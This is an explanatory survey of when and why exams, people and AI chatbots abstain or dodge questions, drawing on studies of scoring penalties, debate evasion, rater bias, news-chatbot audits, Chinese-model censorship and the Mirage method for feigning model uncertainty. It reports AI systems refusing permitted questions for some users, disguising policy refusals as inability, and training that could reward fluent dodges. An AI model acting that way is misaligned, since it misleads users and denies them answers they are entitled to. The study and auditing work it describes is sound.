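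Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2019), in *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, found a similar gender gap in about 10,000 tests from a mathematics contest in Madrid. On the first 13 questions, blanks and errors both earned 0. On the last 12, a blank earned 1 point and a right answer 5. A blind guess among the five options also earned 1 point on average, so guessing still didn't lower the expected score. Girls left more blanks than boys in both parts, and the gap widened when blanks earned a point. The change moved girls down about 10 further places in a ranking of roughly 1,000.

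Iriberri and Rey-Biel attribute most of the gap to risk aversion, but their evidence is weak. To measure risk aversion, they asked students how sure they had needed to be to answer a question when a blank earned a point, which is close to asking how readily they had left blanks. Baldiga measured it better, using gambles separate from the test.

The Madrid contest rewarded blanks instead of penalising errors. The two methods are equivalent for a model that maximises its expected score, but Espinosa Alejos and Gardeazabal show in *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* that people who dislike risk leave more blanks under a penalty than under the matching reward.

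Studies disagree about whether penalties harm women's results. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, studied Chile's college entrance exam before and after it dropped its penalty. The gender gap in blanks shrank, and gaps in scores narrowed, mainly among high scorers. But Perrone and Funk (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, randomly varied which exam questions carried penalties for more than 500 economics students in Spain. Women outscored men on both kinds of question, and by more on those with penalties. The gap in blanks also varies by subject. In Turkish admissions data, *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* found that women on the quantitative track left more blanks than men in mathematics, but fewer in literature.

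### What a penalty measures

When a test penalises wrong answers, scores depend on willingness to take risks as well as on knowledge. *The don't know option in progress testing* (Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues, 2015) tried to measure both influences in 337 Dutch doctors training in radiology. Each doctor judged 100 statements true or false with a "don't know" option and a penalty of one point per error, then another 100 with neither. Second-half scores, which reflect knowledge, explained 27% of the variation in first-half scores beyond what length of training and other background factors explained. Use of "don't know" explained a further 8%.

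Some of that 8% may still be knowledge, because 100 true-or-false statements measure knowledge imprecisely. The averages suggest that the doctors as a group abstained well. They chose "don't know" for about 28% of the statements. Results from doctors who had to answer the same statements imply that they would have got about half of these right, as they would by guessing. With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, such answers gain nothing on average. Individual doctors may have been too cautious or too bold.

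Medical students seem to have been less accurate judges of what they knew. van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*, followed 5,914 students whose schools replaced a test that allowed "don't know" with one that didn't. Among students with equal scores on the old test, those who had chosen "don't know" more often generally did better on the new one, so they had probably withheld some useful knowledge. The effect was about twice as large in first-year students as in fifth-year students, which fits the idea that people learn to use the option. However, the study wasn't randomised, and the pattern reversed for some fifth-year students.

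Penalties also have the advantage of reducing the noise that forced guesses add to scores. In the radiology test, the reliability of the scores (how consistently the questions ranked people) was 0.74 with the penalty and 0.62 without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

#### Why the SAT dropped its penalty

In 2014, the College Board announced that from 2016 the SAT would no longer deduct a quarter of a point for each wrong answer. College Board (2014) described counting only right answers as "simpler, more transparent" and didn't mention gender or risk. Education Week (2014) reported that the change was meant to take some of the strategy out of test-taking. The statistician Howard Wainer, who had spent 21 years at the company that produces the SAT, objected in *Musing About Changes in the SAT*, published in Chance, that the change would encourage random guessing and make scores slightly less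 accurate. He expected the effect to be small because he recalled that scores with and without the penalty were almost perfectly correlated.

The case against penalizing wrong answers is weaker for language models. A college wants to know what an applicant has learned, and the applicant's attitude to risk distorts that measurement. People who use a model bear the consequences of its errors, so they also need to know how readily it answers.

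### Whether listeners notice a dodge

A spoken evasion may be harder to notice than a blank on an exam paper. Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, tested whether listeners notice evasion, using recordings of a mock political debate. One speaker gave the same answer about universal health care in every version, but the moderator's question was about health care, illegal drugs or the War on Terror. Afterwards, listeners had to pick which of four questions the moderator had asked. Rogers and Norton counted a dodge as detected if the listener picked correctly.

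The first experiment varied what 333 listeners paid attention to. When the question had been about drugs, 39% of those given no special instructions remembered it. The figure was 25%, no better than chance, among those told to consider whether they liked the speakers, and 69% among those told to check whether the speakers answered the questions. Many of the others thought the moderator had asked about health care.

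In two further experiments, with 243 and 275 people, listeners also rated the speaker's honesty, likeability, trustworthiness and competence. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Experiment | What the speaker did | Remembered the question | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Answered the question | 82% | 3.46 |
| Second | Answered a similar question | 54% | 3.28 |
| Second | Answered a very different question | 70% | 2.75 |
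| Third | Answered the question fluently | 84% | 3.31 |
| Third | Answered the question with "um"s and pauses | 84% | 2.78 |
| Third | Answered a similar question fluently | 67% | 3.24 |

Answering a similar question instead of the one asked hardly affected the speaker's rating, but the obvious dodge lowered it. In the third experiment, listeners rated the fluent dodge clearly higher than the halting but relevant answer.

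The fourth experiment tested a simple remedy, which was to show the question on screen during the answer. With the question displayed, 88% of viewers remembered that it had been about drugs, compared with 39% without it. Rogers and Norton warn that a vague caption such as "the economy" could instead make a dodge easier.

These experiments measured memory for the question, and a listener can remember a question without noticing that the answer missed it. The listeners were also bystanders, whereas chatbot users have typed the question themselves and can still see it, so they would probably notice a change of subject more often. They may find it harder to notice when a reply stays on the subject but leaves out the fact they wanted, especially if they know little about the subject.

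### Why people equivocate

The psychologist Janet Bavelas and her co-workers attribute vague answers to the speaker's situation rather than character. They argue that people equivocate when every direct answer would have bad consequences. In *A Situational Explanation of Discourse*, Bavelas, Black and colleagues tested the theory at the Liberal Party of Canada's 1984 leadership convention. They asked delegates whether the party could win the next election under John Turner, the leading candidate. Turner's supporters could simply say yes. For a rival's supporters, "yes" would help Turner and "no" would disparage their own party, so the theory predicts vaguer answers from them.

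Interviews with Tony Blair during the 1997 British election campaign fit the theory closely. *Equivocation and the rhetoric of modernization* (2000) reports that Blair equivocated on questions about Labour's modernisation when every direct answer would have hurt him, and replied when at least one would not. The association was 0.87, where 1 would be perfect. The result depends on the analysts' judgment of which questions put Blair in that position, and a vague answer could make a question look more awkward to them.

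Openly declining to answer has its own drawback, because it lets the listener see why the speaker is avoiding the question (*Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation*, 1998). Listeners may also accept some vagueness. According to research quoted in Improbable Research's *Nonstraightforwardness* (2012), people judge equivocal messages appropriate when every direct answer would have bad consequences, but not otherwise.

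A language model's training can have a similar structure whether or not the model feels any such conflict. If raters mark down both wrong answers and "I don't know", a vague reply may earn the highest score.

### How users respond to doubt

Expressions of doubt can help users. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. The improvement seems to have come from participants relying less on the system's wrong answers, though some still followed them. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

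Without such signals, people tend to trust models too much. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that users overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's ordinary explanations. Longer explanations raised users' confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, users became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

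### How raters respond to doubt

People may give an expression of doubt a low rating even when it helps them. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined the human preference data that developers use to train models and found a bias against text that expresses uncertainty. This bias can be reasonable when a model hedges an answer it should know, but it does harm when the doubt is justified.

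Confident wording can also hide mistakes from raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that the assertiveness of a reply distorted how many factual errors raters saw in it. They also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive.

Developers usually train a *reward model* to predict raters' preferences, then use its scores to train the language model. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models gave higher scores to replies that stated high confidence, regardless of the quality of the reply. This bias can therefore affect far more replies than people read.

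#### Could training reward a fluent dodge?

These studies of raters concern how confident a reply sounds. They don't compare an honest "I don't know" with a fluent answer to a different question, and neither do the debate experiments, in which no speaker admitted ignorance. The idea that training could favour the evasive answer is therefore an inference, but simple arithmetic shows how it could happen.

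Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly. Raters give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", −1 for an error or a dodge they notice, and 0.9 for a dodge they miss. These scores are invented, but the detection rates below, without and with the question on screen, come from Rogers and Norton's fourth experiment.

| Reply | Average score if 39% notice a dodge | Average score if 88% notice a dodge |
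|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| Fluent answer to a similar question | 0.16 | −0.77 |

The dodge scores higher than the honest reply whenever fewer than about 47% of raters notice it. In this example, raters don't mark down "I don't know". If they did, more raters could notice the dodge and it would still score higher.

Raters normally have the question in front of them, which should bring them closer to the second column. But if a developer asks only which reply they prefer, their task resembles that of the listeners who were judging whether they liked the speakers, the group that was worst at remembering the question. Asking raters first whether the reply answers the question might make them less likely to choose dodges. A developer could test this by giving two groups of raters the same honest abstentions and fluent dodges, and asking only one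 group to check relevance before choosing.

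## Observations of deployed systems

Between August 2024 and August 2025, the leading chatbots stopped declining questions about the news. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots on false claims that are spreading online. It gives each chatbot ten claims, each phrased as a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious request that tries to get around safeguards (Euronews, 2025). *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (NewsGuard, 2025) reports that the share of non-answers fell from 31% to 0% over the year, while the share of replies repeating the false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

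NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search. The older chatbots often replied that their information ended at a certain date, or declined to discuss a sensitive subject. The newer ones search for sources online and sometimes rely on unreliable ones.

### Was answering more questions an improvement?

The share of replies that refuted the false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. For every 31 fewer non-answers, there were 14 more correct replies and 17 more false ones. If a correct reply earns one point and a non-answer earns zero, the change was an improvement only if a false reply loses less than about 0.8 points. That penalty is low for repeating propaganda, but perhaps not for a minor error about a budget bill.

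NewsGuard's "fail rate" counts both non-answers and false claims. By that measure the chatbots improved, with the rate falling from 49% to 35%. The headline that false information nearly doubled is also correct.

Comparing two Augusts is risky because the claims change every month. NewsGuard (2025) gives counts for June 2025, and its *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives the shares for July. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

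| Month | False claim repeated | No answer | Claim refuted | False among answers | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% | 33 |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% | 32 |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% | 55 |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% | 30 |

If the comparison had ended in July 2025, it would have shown far fewer non-answers, many more correct replies and almost no increase in false ones. The chatbots can't have changed that much in a month. The August claims were probably harder, or reliable reports about them were scarcer. The fall in non-answers is large enough to be credible, but the table is weak evidence that this fall caused the rise in false replies. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate of false claims at just over 28% in January 2026, within the previous summer's range.

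The averages also hide differences between companies. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that Claude's rate of false claims was the same in both Augusts, while Gemini's rose from 7% to 17%.

#### When declining counts as success

NewsGuard hasn't always scored a non-answer as a failure. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* summarises an earlier audit with 570 prompts, in which the chatbots refuted the false claim 245 times and declined to respond 144 times. The audit counted both as containing no misinformation, which makes 68% of the replies acceptable. The figure would be 43% under the later scoring, because only the refutations would count.

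Neither rule suits all three kinds of prompt. A person who neutrally asks whether something happened deserves an answer if reliable reports exist, but declining is a good response to someone who wants help spreading a lie. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) tested the malicious case with voice assistants. When asked to read out false claims in the style of a radio report, ChatGPT Voice complied 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ declined every time. Alexa+ was right to decline, but one would also have to ask it to read out true reports on the same subjects to know whether it would decline those too.

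#### The broadcasters' study

A larger study found fewer refusals and better answers than an earlier one by the BBC alone. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and 21 other organisations in 18 countries. Journalists put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages and judged the replies. BBC and EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports 17 refusals in 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the earlier study.

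The BBC's own results allow a fairer comparison over those six months. Refusals fell from 13 to 1, and the share of responses with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. Gemini accounted for 12 of the refusals in the first round and none in the second, while the share of its responses with significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%. Google had replaced Gemini's underlying model in the meantime, and evidently a chatbot can refuse less often and become more accurate at the same time. But 13 refusals are too few to have changed the overall rate of problems much in either direction, and some of the questions differed between rounds.

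Low refusal rates don't show that the chatbots answered only when they should have. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini had padded out a reply when the accurate answer was "we don't know". When asked in May 2025 who the Pope was, Copilot named Francis and added that he had died in April. The death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had kept changing, and 47% of responses to questions about it had significant problems, not counting sourcing errors. Giving the toll with a date would have been a good way to hedge.

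Some of the worst replies wrongly rejected the question's premise. Two NASA astronauts had spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days. When a Finnish and a Portuguese broadcaster asked Gemini why the astronauts had been stuck in space, it called this a misconception and suggested that the user might be thinking of a film.

The toolkit that the BBC and EBU published with the study lists both refusing legitimate news questions and an over-confident tone as faults. A developer who worked only on reducing refusals would probably make the over-confidence worse.

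#### Repeating the question

Asking a chatbot a question once doesn't show whether its reply was typical. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a benchmark by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers ten weeks in which staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day. The benchmark's criteria include whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and recognises that its knowledge may be out of date.

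Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood in the more sensitive political questions. Several chatbots presented old figures or policies as current. They also failed to hedge when rules differed across the United Kingdom, giving one part's rules as if they held in all four nations when the accurate reply is "it depends where you live". In a few cases, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

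Repeating questions daily also helps in judging non-answers. If a chatbot declines on Sunday and answers correctly on Monday, Sunday's reply may have been a mistake, or Monday's search may have found a page that didn't exist the day before. To tell which, the auditor would need to keep the sources as well as the replies. New pages don't guarantee better answers, though. In August 2026, Full Fact found chatbots giving misinformation both before and after it published articles correcting the claims.

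#### Summaries that don't appear

In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with web access on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, asking a neutral and a leading question about each. The chatbots refuted the stories about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery, which Russia had actually shelled.

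The AI summaries above search results did worse, and they were often missing. Google showed one for 27 of the 30 questions, and Bing for fewer than half. The companies reveal little about what triggers a summary, so a user can't tell whether one is missing because of doubt, because of a rule about the subject or for no particular reason. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing had got wrong, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. Giving no summary is safer than giving a false one, but these new non-answers were also unexplained, and the audit no longer described the product. Google had updated some of its responses too.

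Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" responses included useful context. The objection has some merit. NPR's scheme has no separate category for declining, so a bare "I can't discuss that" would count as a complete failure, just like a reply that repeated the propaganda. But context can come too late. Meta AI treated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France as a magazine's reporting and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

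### Political questions

In March 2024, Google announced that it was restricting the election questions Gemini would answer. Gemini's standard reply to such a question was that it was "still learning how to answer this question", and it suggested trying Google Search. The policy was public, but the reply attributed the refusal to a lack of ability, so a user who hadn't seen the announcement would not have known about the rule. Doubts about Gemini's reliability may have been the reason for the rule, in which case the reply was incomplete rather than false.

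Researchers put 100 questions to each of three chatbots in the two weeks before the 2024 British general election. According to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, ChatGPT generally answered, while Gemini often didn't. Since the questions were the same, Gemini's failure to answer had more to do with Google's choices than with the difficulty of the subject.

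Not every political non-answer comes from such a blanket rule. The Reuters Institute also describes a late 2023 investigation of Microsoft's Copilot that found both errors and "evasive answers" about Swiss and German elections. Judging from outside, the cause could be a filter that worked inconsistently, uncertainty in the model, or both.

#### Chinese models

Chinese models decline far more questions about Chinese politics than American models do. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, PNAS Nexus, 2026) compared the two groups on 145 such questions. DeepSeek refused 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while the GPT and Llama models refused less than 3%. When the Chinese models answered, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate.

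The wording of a refusal often suggests that the system is unable to answer. When The Guardian asked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025 about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the chatbot replied that the matter was beyond its "current scope". China's published rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", but the reply didn't mention any restrictions.

False answers are harder to interpret. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Its training may have taught it to steer users away from him. Alternatively, censors may have removed so much about Liu from the Chinese internet that the model learned almost nothing about him and invented an answer, as models do with unfamiliar names.

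The Chinese models also refused more when Pan and Xu asked in English, a language in which these events are thoroughly documented, which makes missing training data a less convincing explanation for the refusals. Training data still affects models' answers, though. NPR describes a study in Nature in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, which the researchers attributed to the government's control of the media.

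#### Telling inability from policy

A researcher can learn more about the cause by varying the question and the system. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Test | The model can't answer | An open policy | A concealed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about an equally well-documented event in another country | Often fails there too | Answers | Answers |
| Reword the question or disguise the name | Still fails | May answer | May answer |
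| Run the model without the provider's filters | Still fails | May answer | May answer |
| Compare the reply with the provider's rules | Truthfully admits ignorance | Says that a rule applies | Claims ignorance or changes the subject |

The first three tests separate inability from policy, and only the last separates an open policy from a concealed one. No test is conclusive by itself. A model might contain more information about one massacre than another because its training text did. Removing filters doesn't remove a policy built into the model by training. Running a model without its provider's filters also usually requires downloadable weights, which most leading commercial models don't have.

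Internal documents would settle many cases, but outsiders seldom get them. They usually have only text, which can support limited conclusions. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) looked for ten kinds of "hidden intention" in publicly available models, including strategic vagueness, excessive caution and political slant. For each kind, they wrote five prompts likely to bring it out and tried them on three models. Every model produced at least one example.

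As Srivastav and colleagues make clear, this shows that such replies exist but not how common they are. It is also weak evidence of intention. The annotators could recognise a vague reply to a controversial question, but "it depends" may be vague because the company wants to avoid trouble, because raters liked balanced answers in training, or because the answer really does depend on the circumstances.

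Automatic detection is even harder when evasion is rare. Suppose 1 reply in 1,000 is covertly evasive, and a detector catches 90% of evasive replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag about 51 of every 1,000 replies, of which at most one is evasive. Srivastav and colleagues found that using larger models and reasoning models as detectors didn't solve this problem.

### Who gets the non-answers

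The same chatbot sometimes answers a question for one person and declines it for another. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The biographies differed in the user's education, command of English and country of origin. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker, and 3.6% when there was no biography.

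For less educated users from Iran or Russia, the model also declined some questions about nuclear power, anatomy and history that it answered correctly for others. Like the results of a forced-answer test, those correct answers show that the model had the knowledge, which rules out the most innocent explanation for declining. A safety rule could in principle justify treating users differently, but it is hard to see why answering a question about anatomy would be harmful only when the user has little schooling.

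The biographies were invented, few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, and the three models tested are old. But many chatbots now remember earlier conversations, so they may have this kind of information without the user supplying it each time. An auditor could repeat the experiment on any current chatbot in an afternoon.

Language makes a difference too. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) report a NewsGuard audit of ten chatbots in seven languages. In Russian and Chinese, more than half of the replies either repeated a false claim or gave no answer. Because that figure combines the two, it doesn't show how often users were misled and how often they got no answer, problems that would need different remedies.

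#### A uniform threshold can widen the gap

A model can treat users unequally without knowing anything about them. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues studied classifiers that abstain below the same confidence threshold for everyone. Abstaining raised average accuracy on five image and text datasets, but it often helped groups that already had high accuracy much more than others, and it lowered accuracy for some groups.

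This happens when a model is confidently wrong about a group. A classifier that has learned to recognise water birds partly by the water behind them will be sure of itself, and mistaken, when it sees a land bird by a lake. With invented numbers, the effect of one threshold might look like this:

| Group | Accuracy when answering all 100 cases | Cases answered with a threshold | Accuracy on those |
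|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90% | 80 | 98% |
| Minority | 60% | 40 | 50% |
| Both | 75% | 120 | 82% |

People in the minority group get an answer half as often as people in the majority, and the answers they do get are worse than before. A developer could miss both problems by reading only the bottom row, which looks good.

Jones and colleagues remedied this by training the classifier to be similarly accurate across groups before it abstained on anything. Abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. Raising the threshold can't achieve this, because the minority's errors are among the most confident answers. Their classifiers are much simpler than chatbots, but the mechanism requires only a confidence score and a threshold, so it could affect any abstention method that uses them.

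### Operators with a motive

A company could also produce such a gap on purpose. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants, but openly rejecting them might attract a regulator's attention. It therefore trains its model to be "uncertain" about them, so that the lender appears merely cautious, and sends them to a slow and demanding manual review, where many give up.

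They built a training method, Mirage, to show that this is feasible. For most people the model trains as usual. For the targeted group, training pulls its probabilities toward an even split, with a small advantage *ε* for the correct answer. If there are *C* possible answers, the correct one should get a probability of

*ε* + (1 − *ε*)/*C*.

With two outcomes, repaid or not, and *ε* at 0.2, the model's confidence is 60%. If the lender decides automatically only above 75%, nearly everyone in the group goes to manual review. The model still gives the correct outcome the higher probability, so its accuracy hardly changes and an auditor who checks only accuracy won't notice the lowered confidence. The lender can also still use the prediction privately.

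Calibration exposes the lender, because the model is right about the targeted group far more often than its reported 60% confidence implies. The audit sorts predictions into bands by confidence and compares the average confidence in each band with the actual accuracy. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each band.

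The table gives results for four sets of real data. Calibration errors are in percentage points.

| Prediction | Targeted group | Share of data | Accuracy in group, before → after | Average calibration error, before → after | Error in the targeted band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, low credit score, home-improvement loan | 2% | 93.6% → 93.7% | 0.9 → 2.9 | 11 |
| Income | Married people in professional jobs | 8% | 76.3% → 76.3% | 1.1 → 2.3 | 9 |
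| Age from a photo | White men | 23% | 61.7% → 61.8% | 6.7 → 17.3 | 33 |
| Type of object | Willow trees | 1% | 92.0% → 92.2% | 6.6 → 18.2 | 58 |

In the loan data, the average error stays below 3 points after the manipulation, which might not worry anyone, but the error in the targeted band is 11 points. The audit therefore sets a limit for each band instead of relying on the average. Even 11 points understates the deception, since the model is right about 94% of the targeted group while reporting around 60% confidence. The band presumably also contains people for whom the model's uncertainty is real, and including them lowers the band's measured error.

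#### Auditing a secret model

Because the lender won't want to hand over its model, the proposed audit, Confidential Guardian, uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The lender first commits to a particular model so that it can't swap in another. It then proves that this model produced the stated probabilities on the auditor's data and that the error in every band is below the agreed limit.

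For the loan model, the proof takes 0.42 seconds per person, so checking 1,000 people takes seven minutes. For the much larger photo model, Rabanser and colleagues estimate 333 seconds per image, so checking 1,000 images would take almost four days on the laptop they used. Leading language models are much larger still.

The audit works only if the auditor's data includes enough of the people the lender is avoiding. A random sample of 1,000 borrowers would contain about 22 from the targeted group. The more of this group Rabanser and colleagues removed from the reference data, the harder the manipulation became to detect. An auditor therefore needs either some suspicion about who is being turned away or a great deal of data. Letting the lender supply the data is cheaper, but then the auditor has to trust the lender not to leave those people out.

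The lender can also make the false uncertainty milder and harder to detect by choosing a larger *ε*, but this makes it harder to separate the targeted people from everyone else.

Failing the audit doesn't prove bad intent, because models can become miscalibrated by accident. Rabanser and colleagues treat a failure as grounds for further investigation. A lender with bad intent could also pass the audit. If it left the model's confidence alone but required 97% confidence for these applicants and 75% for everyone else, the calibration could be perfect. The auditor would have to check the rule for abstaining as well as the confidence it uses.

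The lender is hypothetical, and the experiments show that feigned uncertainty is possible, not that any institution uses it. Applying the same audit to a chatbot would be harder, because "I don't know" comes without a number to check. An auditor could still run forced-answer tests on questions the chatbot had declined and compare its accuracy across groups of users. If it were right 90% of the time for one group and 30% for another, uncertainty alone wouldn't explain the difference.
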